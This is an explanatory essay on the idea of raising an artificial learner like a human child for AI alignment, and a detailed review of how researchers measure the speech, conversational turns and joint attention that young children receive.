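# How much caregiver interaction a human childhood contains, and whether AI developers could supply it

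## The proposal to raise an artificial learner, and why the amount of interaction matters

Some AI safety researchers propose building an artificial learner with human-like social instincts and raising it among people, roughly as parents raise a child. The proposal is one answer to the alignment problem, which is how to get an AI system to have goals that people can live with. Nobody knows how to write human values as a program, but most children pick up a serviceable set from the people around them. Descriptions of the proposal often reduce the upbringing to a phrase such as "a loving family", but such an upbringing takes a very large amount of other people's time.

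### Turing's child machine

The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) wanted a machine that could pass for a person in written conversation, and he proposed programming the mind of a child and then educating it because writing the whole program directly would take too long. He doubted that the machine would need more than a billion binary digits of storage, and he wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty programmers working steadily for fifty years might finish the job if they threw nothing away.

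Turing compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and hoped that so little mechanism would be easy to program. He assumed, as a first approximation, that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a human child, but he didn't estimate how much that was. The alternative was some three thousand worker-years of programming. He also expected to need several upbringings, because the first child machine would probably be a poor one. The experimenter would teach it, see how well it learned, and then try another.

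Turing also saw that the channel between teacher and pupil limits what can be taught. The case of Helen Keller, the American writer who was deaf and blind from early childhood, persuaded him that a pupil can learn without sight or hearing as long as communication runs in both directions. Rewards and punishments alone would be far too narrow a channel, because the pupil can receive no more information than the number of rewards and punishments applied. A child who had to discover the text of a poem by guessing, and was hit for every wrong guess, would take many blows before learning it. Turing wrote that rewards and punishments could be "at best" a part of teaching, and that the machine also needed other, "unemotional" channels such as a language. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) misreads him when it attributes to him the view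 that education consists only of rewards and punishments.

Later writers took the comparison with child-rearing more literally. Stinson's *Raising an AI Teenager* describes Ted Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects*, in which caretakers raise digital agents from birth to adolescence. In *Raising good robots*, the philosopher Regina Rini (2017) presented parenting as a method people already have for teaching morals to alien intelligences. *Develop Anthropomorphic AGI to Save Humanity from Itself*, a prize-competition essay, recommends building a brain-like AI that people would raise and educate much like a human child.

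### Instincts plus experience

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws heavily on neuroscience, has reduced the proposal to a formula. It concerns "brain-like AGI", meaning artificial general intelligence (a machine with the broad abilities of a person) that learns by something like the brain's own methods. In the version that Byrnes revised in January 2026, it runs:

> suitable innate social instincts + suitable life experience = an AGI with prosocial goals and values

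Byrnes calls this somewhat oversimplified. On his account, the brain is a reinforcement learner. It tries things, receives an internal signal of how good or bad the result was, and changes its behaviour accordingly. The innate drives are the rule that produces the signal. *New version of intro to brain-like AGI safety* gives two examples: pain is bad, and eating when hungry is good. Social instincts are the drives that concern other people, such as caring what others think of you. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes locates them in the hypothalamus and brainstem and describes them as innate reactions that contribute to social behaviour and moral intuitions.

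A social instinct in this sense is whatever circuitry makes some kind acts feel worth doing. It is different from the concept of kindness, which a machine could learn from a dictionary. Engineers would have to understand this circuitry before they could install it, and nobody does yet. Byrnes would also edit it to reduce the pleasure people take in others' misfortune and perhaps increase compassion. He thinks the two can be separated, though he expects side effects.

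Byrnes argues that a loving family is not enough by itself. People occasionally raise a wolf or a chimpanzee from birth in a human home, with affection and firm boundaries, and the animal often ends up mauling someone. Byrnes also gives the example of a rock, which would still be a rock after the same upbringing. When a defender of upbringing objected that a rock is not an AI, Byrnes described an AI that wanders about the house until it finds a chessboard and then plays chess against itself for ten years. It has the same surroundings as the family's children but learns only chess from them.

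These cases rest on an argument that Byrnes takes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Children tend to respond to kindness in certain ways because natural selection built those responses into humans. A machine will respond to kindness only if someone designs the response. Similarly, an AI placed in a nursery to learn to get along with other children by playing with them would want to play only if someone had given it a social drive. Without that desire, it would not be having a human childhood, even in the same nursery.

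This is a strong argument against relying on experience alone, but it doesn't settle how much experience contributes once the instincts are there. As a starting point, Byrnes suggests mostly forgetting about the childhood environment, because a brain-like AGI would keep learning after its release, much as grown children in a distant city drop habits their parents drilled into them. But he acknowledges that people from very different cultures end up with systematically different ideas of a good life, and that children from the worst orphanages suffer lasting harm. An AGI might also take irreversible actions early, or alter its own code, and so make the effects of its childhood permanent.

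Jilk and colleagues (2017) had already proposed the same order of work. They argued that drives promoting social interaction may be essential to both the mental development and the friendliness of "neuromorphic" AGI, which imitates the essential computations of human thought. They recommended a family upbringing, but only for a machine that already has such drives. Byrnes thinks this would probably work but doubts that it is necessary or practical, partly because he suspects that children learn more by watching people than by interacting with them, and partly because conversation at human speed would slow the training of a much faster machine.

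The second term of the formula, experience, still has no quantity. Byrnes mentions "thousands of hours" of back-and-forth with a person, but this is a supposition in an argument about delay, not a measurement. The open questions are how much experience a childhood contains and whether a developer could buy, record or simulate it.

### How today's language models learn

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are made very differently. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025) divides the process into two stages. In the first, pretraining, the program receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token, a word or a piece of one. The training procedure then adjusts the program's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next slightly more likely. It repeats this across a body of text that the paper puts at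 tera- to petabyte scale. At about six characters to an English word, counting the space, a terabyte holds roughly 170 billion words and a petabyte 170 trillion.

The later stage trains this text predictor to answer questions and behave acceptably. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare the model's answers and training makes the kind they prefer more likely.

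Pretraining involves almost no interaction. The text is full of conversations, quarrels and advice, but as Aydin and colleagues point out, the model only observes these exchanges. Its predictions don't change what comes next in the text. Feedback training is closer to an exchange, because the judgement depends on what the model has just produced. But a choice between two answers conveys at most one bit, the information in a single yes or no, so the model is roughly in the position of Turing's child learning the poem.

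Byrnes illustrates what prediction leaves out with a hypothetical model that learns only to predict a video of a household. The model will learn to produce "I'm hungry" when the people in the video would say it. If it has an internal hunger signal, it will learn to ignore that signal, which doesn't help predict the video. If the mother says "How are" and pauses, the model will finish her sentence.

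The defender of upbringing replied that GPT-4 had picked up many human concepts without having a body. That is a fair point about what text can teach, but it doesn't help the case for an upbringing. As Byrnes answered, such a model behaves like a person because it has imitated an enormous quantity of human writing, and no child learns that way. Language models are therefore poor evidence for or against his formula. They do show that an AI can learn a great deal of human-like behaviour without a caregiver, so anyone who proposes to pay for one has to explain what the caregiver would add.

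Aydin and colleagues would change the training text but keep the training method. In their "model raising", an existing language model rewrites the training material as the experiences of a single "I", who might read *Moby Dick* or learn about forestry from a kind grandfather. Simple material comes first and hard moral dilemmas later. They expect values learned this way to be harder to remove later, but they offer only a sketch and report no experiment. Compared with a childhood, this is an odd kind of raising, because the learner has no innate drives and the grandfather's lines are written before the learner has said anything.

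### Parenting as a model for policy and care

Other writers recommend parenting without saying much about what the learner must bring to it. In the most recent example, *Raising AI* (2026), the University of Washington computer scientist Chirag Shah argues that people should give AI systems autonomy in stages, with strict rules while the systems' abilities are narrow, explanation and negotiation as they broaden, and partnership once a system surpasses people in some fields. According to the University of Washington Information School's *In 'Raising AI,' professor draws parallels from parenthood* (2026), the idea came from watching his control over his own children run out. Shah borrows parenting as a demanding method of oversight that requires adults to be present for years, and he says outright that he is not calling AI a child.

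Shah calls parenting a proven method, refined over a few hundred thousand years, but it is proven only on human children. Byrnes's wolf is a direct objection, since the same method has a bad record with a creature that has different drives. Shah's stages may still be a sensible way to decide when to trust a system with more authority, but they don't explain how the system comes to deserve that trust, which is the subject of Byrnes's formula.

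*The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* goes further by proposing "autonomy-supporting parenting", which begins with strong guidance and gradually transfers decisions to the AI. People would negotiate goals with the system and include its preferences in the rewards that train it. The paper predicts that AI systems raised this way would deceive less and handle unforeseen cases better, but says the idea still needs testing.

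In her 2023 column *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik argues that parents, grandparents and preschool teachers already deal with an alignment problem, because they have to raise independent beings who share their values but can also revise them. In *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, Rousse (2026) cites a related idea from the writer Brian Christian, that training an AI resembles raising a child because both aim to produce an agent that can act on its own in a changing world.

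Gopnik does not think today's chatbots are candidates for such care. Her 2026 essay *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* makes its case through three stories, about a golem, a pot of stone soup and a digital child. According to the John Templeton Foundation's report on a talk in which she used the first two, the travellers in the soup story claim to make it from stones, but the villagers supply everything that gives it flavour. Language models, on this view, similarly draw on what millions of people have put in, and are a cultural technology like print or libraries. She said that a system which explored the outside world by itself and revised its beliefs as a result would be closer to the intelligence of a two-year-old. For Gopnik, then, the question of care arises if such an agent appears, while Byrnes wants to know how to build one that would benefit from the care.

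### Three routes of supply, and some terms

A developer who accepted the formula and already had the instincts could supply the experience through recordings, a machine-made caregiver, or live people. Recordings could be audio, video or transcripts of family life, or a body of text with no more words than a child might encounter. BabyLM, a yearly research challenge that began in 2023, tests a version of this by having entrants train language models within that word limit. A machine-made caregiver is usually a teacher model, a larger, already trained language model that plays the caregiver for a smaller one.

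Unlike a recording, a teacher model can react to the learner, and at any hour, although much of what it can teach came from text. Live people can react as caregivers do, but this takes their time. If one upbringing can serve many machines, it takes less of that time per machine. A developer can copy a trained model's parameters, and each copy starts with everything the original learned.

Comparing any of these with a real childhood requires counting the same quantities in both, and several of the quantities worth counting are easy to confuse with each other.

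| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Child-directed speech | Speech addressed to the child. Some studies define it by addressee, others by tone of voice. |
| Overheard speech | Speech within the child's hearing that the speaker addresses to someone else. |
| Conversational turn | One change of speaker between an adult and the child within a few seconds, as automatic recorders count it. |
| Joint attention | A period in which child and caregiver attend to the same thing. Stricter definitions also require that each knows the other is doing so. |
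| Contingent response | A response that follows what the child just did and depends on it. |
| Daylong recording | Audio of 10 to 16 hours from a small recorder that the child wears. |
| Care time | Hours in which someone is holding, feeding, playing with or otherwise tending the child. |
| Supervision time | Hours in which someone is responsible for the child and within reach, but busy with something else. |
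| Social bandwidth | The amount of interaction with other people that reaches a learner per unit of time, in hours, words, turns or bits. |

The total amount of speech around a child will be larger than the amount addressed to the child, and a caregiver can supervise a child for hours without doing anything with them. Counts of conversational turns can also differ from counts of contingent responses, because a recorder identifies turns by their timing and so includes remarks that happened to follow a babble but had nothing to do with it.

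## Measuring how much speech a child hears

Most current figures for the speech around young children come from daylong recordings. Software estimates who spoke and how much, and people listen to a small part of the audio to judge what the software can't, mainly whom each speaker was addressing. Choices at each stage can change the result by a factor of two or three, so a figure such as "words per day" means little unless the reader knows how it was produced.

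### From a pocket recorder to a word count

Researchers usually measure how much speech a child hears with LENA (Language Environment Analysis), a commercial recorder with its own software. Kunze, Métais and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Automated Processing of Speech from Child Wearables*, mention anecdotal evidence that more than 95% of articles in the field rely on it. The recorder has a single microphone and sits in a chest pocket that LENA sews into a vest or T-shirt, according to *From data to discovery*. Early models ran for 12 hours. Current ones run for up to 24 hours and cost $219 to $329, according to *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* (2025). In the LENA Research Foundation's reference study, parents switched the recorder on when the child woke and then went about their day. They took it off the child for naps, baths and car rides but left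 it running nearby.

The software cuts the audio into segments and labels each one as a woman, a man, the child wearing the recorder, another child, overlapping speech, television, noise or silence. It assigns the labels by comparing the sound with statistical profiles of each category.

LENA measures speech without transcribing it. To estimate the number of adult words, it separates consonant sounds from vowel sounds in the clear adult segments and feeds the result to a regression model that predicts how many words each segment contains. To count the child's vocalisations, it discards crying, burps and breathing, then counts the remaining bursts of sound, which must be at least 300 milliseconds apart. "Babababa" is one vocalisation, and so is a whole sentence if the child says it without a pause.

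LENA counts a child's sound and an adult's as a conversational turn if no more than five seconds separate them. A response that completes one turn can't also start the next, so the sequences child–adult and child–adult–child each count as one turn.

None of these steps identifies whom an adult is speaking to. The adult word count covers every adult word that registers clearly, usually from within about ten feet (three metres), so a parent's conversation with a plumber counts the same as a bedtime story. Researchers who use the system sometimes overlook this. *Couple Relationship Quality and the Infant Home Language Environment* describes its LENA recordings as capturing "infant-directed adult words", but LENA cannot distinguish these from other adult words.

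A person has to listen to a recording to separate speech addressed to the child from other speech. In *A cross-linguistic examination of young children's everyday language experiences* (Bunce, Soderstrom and colleagues, 2024), coders marked and transcribed every audible utterance in short clips, with a separate track for each speaker. They then chose the intended addressee from seven options: the recorded child alone, another child, an adult, a mixed-age group, an animal, other, or unknown. They could use the surrounding audio to decide. Because this work is slow, studies that identify the addressee cover tens of hours, while studies without that information cover tens of thousands.

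### Hart and Risley's hour a month

Before such recorders existed, the American psychologists Betty Hart and Todd Risley did this work by hand. Observers visited 42 families once a month for three years and recorded one hour each time. They collected more than 1,300 hours of audio, which took another four years to transcribe, code and analyse. From these recordings, Hart and Risley projected in 1995 that by age four, children in poor families would have heard 30 million fewer words addressed to them than children in well-off families. This difference became known as the "30 million word gap".

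The projection greatly magnifies any error in the hourly count. Thirty million words over four years is about 20,500 words a day, or nearly 1,500 an hour over the 14-hour day that Hart and Risley assumed. An error of 100 words in the recorded hour would grow to about two million words by age four.

There were good reasons to expect errors. The visits typically fell in the early evening, when families talk a lot, so the recorded hour probably contained more speech than average. Parents may also have talked more because an observer was in the room. The comparison was between small groups at the extremes, with six children in the lowest-income group, whose families lived on public assistance, and 13 in the highest, whose parents were mostly academic professionals.

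### The Denver recordings

Between 2006 and 2009, the LENA Research Foundation recorded 329 English-speaking families in the Denver area, with children aged 2 to 48 months. Each family recorded one assigned day a month for six months, and 59 of them completed another 32 months. After exclusions, the study had 3,213 recordings, each cut to 12 hours. The recordings include uneventful parts of the day and total about thirty times as much audio as Hart and Risley had.

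| Child's age | Adult words in 12 hours | Child vocalisations | Conversational turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 15,439 | 776 | 271 |
| 6 months | 12,503 | 987 | 242 |
| 12 months | 14,136 | 1,245 | 341 |
| 18 months | 12,262 | 1,634 | 423 |
| 24 months | 12,977 | 2,197 | 547 |
| 36 months | 12,990 | 2,401 | 533 |
| 48 months | 12,128 | 2,071 | 449 |

Adults spoke about 15,000 words near babies of two to four months in 12 hours. For older children the average was about 12,600, with no further trend by age. One suggested reason is that very young babies spend more time face to face with an adult, for example during feeds, and can't move away.

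Conversational turns rose from about 240 a day at six months to between 530 and 570 in the year after the second birthday. Even at that peak, a turn came only about once every 80 seconds on average. Turns rose no further after the third birthday, when the monthly averages ranged from about 450 to 560. As turns more than doubled, so did the child's own vocalisations, while adults talked about as much as before. Much of the growth in interaction therefore seems to come from the child. An artificial learner that rarely produced anything worth answering might get only as many turns as a six-month-old from the same caregivers, however talkative they were.

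Families varied widely. At 24 months, the average count was 13,000 words, with a standard deviation of about 5,000. If the counts follow a bell curve, roughly a third of children that age had fewer than 8,000 or more than 18,000 words spoken around them. Turns varied even more relative to their average, with a mean of 547 and a standard deviation of 243.

Some of this variation is between days rather than between families. Families' word counts from recordings a month apart correlated at only 0.44, where 1 would be a perfect match. Turn counts were more consistent, at 0.71. When 52 families recorded on two successive days, the average word count fell by 12% from the first day to the second. A single day is therefore a poor guide to how much a particular family talks, although the average over hundreds of families is much more reliable. The sample is also limited, since all the families spoke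 only English and lived in one metropolitan area.

The gap between social groups was also much smaller in these recordings. Children of mothers with a college degree had about 3,000 more adult words a day around them than other children did, or about four million more by age four. The three groups whose mothers had no degree hardly differed. The gap reaches 30 million words only between the most talkative 2% of families and the least talkative 2%. Education was also a weak predictor of how much interaction an individual home had. The more interactive half of the families where the mother hadn't finished high school averaged 451 turns a day, compared with 334 for the less interactive half of the college-educated families.

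This is a good correction to the extrapolation, but it doesn't settle how large the gap is in speech addressed to the child, because the Denver figures include overheard speech, while Hart and Risley counted words addressed to the child. Bergelson, Soderstrom and colleagues, in *Everyday language input and production in 1,001 children from six continents*, cite a pooled analysis in which social status correlated at 0.34 with the amount of infant-directed speech but at only 0.09 with the total amount of talk. Most of the recordings in that analysis were short and made in laboratories, where parents know researchers are watching, so 0.34 may be too high. Still, a count of all the talk in a home could miss a difference in how much of it is addressed to the child.

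### How much of the talk is for the child

Bunce and colleagues measured this directly, using one recording from each of 69 children aged 2 to 36 months in five language groups: North American English, British English, Argentinian Spanish, Tseltal (a Mayan language of Mexico) and Yélî Dnye (spoken on Rossel Island in Papua New Guinea). For most children, a script picked 15 two-minute clips at random from the day. For the Tseltal and Yélî Dnye recordings, it picked nine longer clips. Because the clips were random, a moment of silence, solitary play or adult conversation was as likely to be picked as a moment of peekaboo.

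On average, the children heard 3.66 minutes an hour of speech addressed only to them, from adults or other children, and 10.08 minutes an hour addressed to adults. Over a 12-hour day, the speech addressed only to them would total about 44 minutes. In many of the clips, nobody spoke to the child.

The averages for individual children ranged from 0 to 10.12 minutes an hour. This range exaggerates the real differences between homes, because the coders heard only 22 to 45 minutes of each child's day. An average of zero probably reflects which clips were sampled. Low rates do occur, though. Bunce and colleagues cite estimates of about half a minute an hour among the Tsimane' of Bolivia.

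A similar project five years earlier produced a figure three times as high. Bergelson, Casillas and colleagues (2019), in *What Do North American Babies Hear?*, used daylong recordings of 61 children aged 3 to 20 months in four North American cities. From each recording, they randomly chose 20 stretches of conversation, identified by the LENA software, that each contained at least ten adult segments. Three research assistants judged whether each adult segment was directed at a child or an adult. Per hour, the children heard 11.36 minutes of child-directed speech and 7.3 minutes of adult-directed speech.

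An "hour" in that result is an hour of audio in which adults were already talking. Multiplying the result by 12 to get a daily total of 2 hours and 16 minutes would therefore treat the whole day as conversation. Bergelson and colleagues warned in the 2019 paper that their sampling could not give raw rates over a day. The sampling was designed to compare families, and it works for that purpose.

The two studies differ in more than their sampling. The 2019 coders judged whether speech *sounded* child-directed, so baby talk to a dog or an older brother counted, and a flat "put your shoes on" to the child might not. Bunce and colleagues counted speech only if it was meant for the recorded child alone. They also included speech from other children, which the 2019 study left out, and three of their five groups did not speak English. The two papers don't show how much of the threefold difference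 comes from each of these factors.

The choice affects even basic estimates of how much speech a child receives. In the 2019 sample, 65% of adult speech sounded child-directed. In the 2024 sample, children in all five groups heard more speech between adults than speech to themselves, which made up about 27% of the two combined. Applying these shares to Denver's 12,600 words a day gives about 8,200 or 3,400 words directed to the child. These estimates are rough because the shares come from minutes of speech in other samples, but both are well below the 12,600 words that a planner might otherwise try to supply.

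The studies agree more on patterns than on amounts of speech. Neither found that the amount of speech to the child changed with age, but both found that speech between adults declined as children grew, although in the 2024 data this result depended on how the researchers set up the statistical model. In both studies, most of the speech came from women, who spoke two to three times as much as men in the North American study.

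Bunce and colleagues also found that the number of people present had a strong effect. An average of six people besides the child spoke in each Yélî Dnye clip, compared with fewer than two in each North American clip. Yélî Dnye children heard less speech addressed to them than North American children when the number of speakers was held constant, but there was no evidence of a difference without that adjustment. So a child in a large household may hear about as much speech as a child in a small one, even if each member talks to the child less. This would matter to anyone deciding how many caregivers a child needs.

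Comparing hourly rates also requires knowing which hours each study counted. *Couple Relationship Quality and the Infant Home Language Environment* removed naps from its recordings, which cut their average length from 15.4 hours to 9.1. If nobody spoke during the removed hours, removing them would raise the hourly rate of speech by about 70%.

### A thousand children, without the addressee

In 2023, Bergelson, Soderstrom and colleagues pooled 40,933 hours of LENA recordings and analysed them with automated tools rather than by hand. The recordings covered 1,001 children aged 2 to 48 months in 12 countries, from cities, farming villages and communities that live partly by foraging. By comparison, the coders for Bunce and colleagues transcribed 35.8 hours. Bergelson, Soderstrom and colleagues counted adult vocalisations, meaning separate stretches of adult speech near the child. They combined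 speech to the child with overheard speech because automated tools could not yet separate the two accurately enough.

Children produced about 27 more vocalisations an hour for every 100 more that adults produced, and this figure grew by 16 with each year of age. The mother's education, the child's sex and growing up with more than one language predicted neither how much children vocalised nor how much adults talked. The child's age didn't predict the amount of adult talk either, which fits the flat word counts in Denver.

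The link between adult talk and child talk doesn't show that one causes the other. Talkative children may draw more talk from adults, although we would then expect adults to talk more around older children, who vocalise more, and they did not. Talkative parents may also have talkative children for genetic reasons. The study is good evidence that total adult talk varies a great deal within very different societies, but it gives no estimate of how much of that talk a child needs.

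### What the software gets wrong

The LENA Research Foundation checked its software against 70 hours of human transcription. The software correctly identified 68% to 82% of adult and child segments, and when it labeled a segment as adult or child, it was correct about as often. Most disagreements involved speech that the software had labeled as overlap or noise. Its word estimates were on average 2% below the transcribers' counts.

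Other researchers' tests have been less favourable. *Fifteen Years of Child-Centered Long-Form Recordings* (Peurey, Lavechin and colleagues, 2025) summarises a review of 33 such tests. On average, LENA found 64% of the segments that belonged to a given type of speaker (its recall), and 59% of the labels it assigned were correct (its precision). Recall ranged from 11% to 80% across studies.

The correlation between automatic and human counts, which researchers often cite to defend automatic counts, shows only that the software puts recordings in roughly the right order. The median correlation was 0.74 in the 1,001-child study, which is similar to other standard measures of infant development. But a recorder that missed exactly half the speech in every home would still correlate perfectly with the true counts. Ranking families is enough for many questions in child development, but anyone who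 wants to reproduce the amount of speech in a childhood needs the total. The 2% figure is more relevant to that purpose, though it comes from the system's own developer and from American homes.

#### Speech that never reaches the count

Some speech is too distant or faint for the recorder to pick up. A parent's body can cover the microphone while the child is being carried, and some families leave the recorder on a table or in a drawer. Peurey and colleagues found that software detected adults less reliably in rooms with more echo and background noise. The choice of recorder also matters, and price doesn't predict accuracy. In a laboratory test they describe, a speaker-labelling program scored 68 out of 100 with one USB recorder and 45 with another that looked identical. The higher score was about the same as that of LENA's own software with its far more expensive recorder. They found no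 significant difference in rural villages, although they had expected larger households and animal noise to make the results worse.

LENA leaves overlapping speech out of its adult word count by design. *The Effect of LENA (Language ENvironment Analysis) for Children with Hearing Loss*, which includes a small test of the system in Danish, defends this by arguing that children need a clearer signal than adults do to make out speech. If so, the child couldn't have used some of the omitted speech anyway. The paper also points out that tests of LENA are weaker when human transcribers follow its counting rules, because they too omit noisy and overlapping passages and so are more likely to agree with it.

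#### Turns that were not exchanges

A parent who talks on the phone while holding a babbling baby can produce a series of counted turns. Accidental turns like these should become more common as either party talks more, since more sounds will fall within five seconds of each other by chance. This could explain part of the rise in turns between six months and two years. The tests of speaker labels and word counts described above don't measure how many counted turns were real exchanges, so the figure of 550 turns a day is safer to read as a count of alternations within five seconds than as a count of conversations.

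#### The wrong speaker

Mislabelling speakers adds bias as well as random noise. In the foundation's own test, the software took 7% of children's vocalisations for adult speech. At that rate, a child who vocalises 1,000 times a day adds 70 false adult vocalisations to the count, and a child who vocalises 3,000 times adds 210. The second child's parents will appear more talkative even if both sets of parents talk the same amount.

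Gautheron, Kidd and colleagues (2025) looked for such effects with LENA and with the Voice Type Classifier (VTC), a free alternative that uses a neural network, in *Classification errors distort findings in automated speech processing*. In one daylong recording, LENA detected fewer than 200 vocalisations by men, and VTC detected more than 2,000. In 6,638 clips of 15 seconds, human coders' labels showed no correlation between how much the recorded child vocalised and how much other children did. VTC's labels showed a clear correlation of 0.39, and LENA's showed a weak one of 0.07.

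This matters for the 1,001-child study, whose main result is a correlation between adult and child vocalisations. The researchers repeated the analysis with VTC on 11 of the 18 collections of recordings and found the same pattern, so a quirk of LENA is unlikely to explain the correlation. But both programs confuse children with adults, and an error they share could still explain it. Gautheron and colleagues found that mislabelling distorts estimates of the long-term effect of adult talk on children's speech less than it distorts, for example, estimates of the effect of having siblings. The link is therefore probably real, but its exact size is uncertain.

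The errors can also depend on the thing a researcher wants to measure. When Bergelson and colleagues compared LENA's labels with their coders' in 2019, the labels differed 22.1% of the time on whether an adult was a man or a woman, or whether the sound was speech. LENA was more likely to mislabel a man as a woman when he was using baby talk, so it counts some of fathers' speech as mothers'.

### Better classifiers and corrected totals

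Kunze and colleagues spent three years trying to improve VTC. Their best version builds on Whisper, a speech-recognition model already trained on a large amount of audio. They tested it on 20 hours of recordings not used in training, and had a second human coder label the same audio. The scores below combine precision and recall, and 100 would mean perfect agreement with the first coder.

| Speaker | VTC (2020) | Whisper version (2025) | Second human coder |
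|---|---|---|---|
| Child wearing the recorder | 68.2 | 68.4 | 79.7 |
| Other children | 30.5 | 20.6 | 60.4 |
| Men | 41.2 | 56.7 | 67.6 |
| Women | 63.7 | 68.9 | 71.5 |
| Average | 50.9 | 53.6 | 69.8 |

The software now identifies women's speech almost as well as a second human listener does. It is far worse at identifying other children's speech, and the new version did worse at this than the old one. This matters most where siblings and cousins do much of the talking. In an earlier comparison, LENA scored lower than VTC for every type of speaker, with 43 against 63 for women. Two trained people listening to the same audio also often disagree about who is speaking, which lowers the human scores.

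Kunze and colleagues concluded that more hand-labelled recordings would help more than better models. They asked other researchers for some, but the usable recordings they were offered would have enlarged their training set by only 14%. *BabyHuBERT* (2025) addresses the shortage with a model that first learns from unlabelled recordings in several languages.

People also find it hard to decide whom an utterance is for. In the data of Bunce and colleagues, agreement between coders on the addressee ranged from 0.32 to 0.64 across the collections, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The second coder did not always speak the language. Most disagreements were about whether there was a single audible speaker, and relatively few were about who was being addressed. The 2019 coders, who judged tone of voice in segments that LENA had already cut out, reached 0.82 on a similar scale. Tone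 may be easier to judge consistently, but it is a less direct measure of whether anyone was talking to the child.

Gautheron and colleagues propose correcting the totals without relabelling the audio. They use about 28 hours of hand-labelled audio to estimate how often the software misses each type of speaker or mistakes one for another. For the remaining recordings, they estimate which true totals would most plausibly have produced the software's counts. With the correction, agreement on women's speech between LENA and totals projected from human labelling rose from 0.02 to 0.81, where 1 is perfect, and for VTC it rose from 0.15 to 0.85.

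These large improvements suggest that the uncorrected totals were very inaccurate. But the correction assumes that the human labels are true and that the software's error rates don't change with the child's age. It also doesn't separate speech addressed to the child from other speech, so a corrected total still includes phone calls.

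## Measuring shared attention, touch and hours of care

Speech is only part of what a caregiver provides. Word counts leave out a parent silently turning a toy so that a baby can reach its button, or someone carrying the baby for an hour without talking. Researchers measure this kind of care with eye trackers, time diaries and observers who follow one child all day. Eye trackers record detail down to a fraction of a second, but only for a few minutes, while diaries cover whole days but include little about how the adult and child interacted.

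### How eye trackers measure joint attention

Nobody can observe attention directly, so most recent work on joint attention uses gaze direction as a proxy. In experiments by the psychologists Chen Yu and Linda Smith, a parent and a one-year-old sit across a small table from each other and play with three unfamiliar toys. Both wear a head-mounted eye tracker. One camera films the wearer's right eye in infrared, another films the scene in front, and software marks where the wearer is looking with a crosshair. The room and everyone's clothes are white and each toy is a single bright colour, which makes it easy to see what the crosshair is on. The video has 30 frames a second, and for each frame coders mark whether the wearer is looking at a toy, the partner's face, or neither.

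This produces two streams of gaze, one for each person. Measuring joint attention from them requires a rule for what counts, and Yu and Smith (2013), in *Joint Attention without Gaze Following*, applied two rules to the same play sessions. The first counts every frame in which both people are looking at the same toy or at each other's faces. The second ignores glances away of less than 300 milliseconds and then keeps only episodes that last at least half a second.

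| | Frame by frame | Sustained |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the session in joint attention | 42.6% | 51.4% |
| Looking at the same toy | 32.8% | 41.6% |
| Looking at each other's faces | 9.8% | 9.5% |
| Episodes per minute | 22.6 | 9.3 |
| Average length of an episode | 0.85 seconds | 2.45 seconds |

The second rule gives more time in joint attention, because it fills in the gaps, but fewer than half as many episodes. Joint attention takes up 33% to 51% of the same sessions, depending on the rule and on whether eye contact counts. The share also varies with the sample. Under the second rule, counting only joint attention to toys, it was 42% in these sessions but 34% in a later experiment with 36 pairs.

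Some of this overlap would happen by chance, because there were few things to look at. The infants looked at toys 62% of the time and the parents 48%. If they had chosen among the three toys independently and evenly, they would have looked at the same one at the same time about 10% of the time. The measured 33% is well above that. Yu and Smith also paired each infant's gaze with a randomly chosen parent's, and the real pairs were much better coordinated than the random ones.

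Neither rule requires the two people to know that they are attending to the same thing, as stricter definitions of joint attention do. If an infant and a parent both happen to be attending to the red toy, all of that time counts. A stricter measure would presumably give a lower figure, but these data can't show how much lower.

### Does the parent's attention lengthen the infant's?

The later experiment, reported in *The Social Origins of Sustained Attention in One-Year-Old Human Infants* (Yu and Smith, 2016), was about infants' ability to concentrate. Infants of 11 to 13 months played for six minutes in all. They looked at the toys 63% of the time and at the parent's face 13% of the time. Most looks were short, about two seconds on average, so the researchers defined sustained attention as an unbroken look at one toy for more than three seconds. These long looks lasted an average of 5.3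 seconds when the parent joined in and 4.4 seconds when the parent did not.

Looks that parents joined after about 2.3 seconds were hardly longer than looks they joined after half a second, and the difference was not statistically significant. This suggests that joined looks weren't longer simply because long looks gave parents more time to join, since the looks joined late should then have been the longest. The length of the shared looking did make a difference, as infants kept their eyes on the toy for another 2.1 seconds after a longer period of it ended, compared with 1.0 second after a shorter one.

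This makes the simple version of the objection unlikely, but something else, such as a part of the toy that had just started to move, could still have held both people's attention at once. Yu and Smith call their results correlational and suggest an experiment in which researchers cue parents when to look. They also measured only where parents looked, and parents looking at a toy often handle it or talk about it too. The finding is decent evidence that a responsive adult helps an infant concentrate from moment to moment, but it doesn't show which part of the adult's behaviour helps or whether the effect builds up over months.

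### Following hands instead of eyes

Infants can reach joint attention more easily by following an adult's hand than by following the adult's gaze, because the hand is already touching the object. Psychologists had long assumed that infants followed gaze, which requires looking at the adult's face and then finding what the adult is looking at. One-year-olds at play seldom look at the adult's face, and the right object is hard to pick out when several are close together. In the 2013 sessions, the parent, the infant or both were holding a toy 93% of the time, and people nearly always look at what they are handling.

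Yu and Smith, in *Hand-eye coordination predicts joint attention* (2017), tested this with 51 toddlers aged 11 to 24 months. Toddlers and parents again spent a good deal of time looking at the same toy, which they did by watching each other's hands. The amount of joint attention tended to vary with how each pair handled toys and followed hands. A draft of the paper, *From infant hands to parent eyes*, reports that the child's age made little difference. It also reports that another 14 toddlers refused to keep the headgear on, and that about a quarter of the 51 toddlers' frames were unusable or showed them looking at something else. The percentages for joint attention count all those frames as time without it, so they are somewhat too low.

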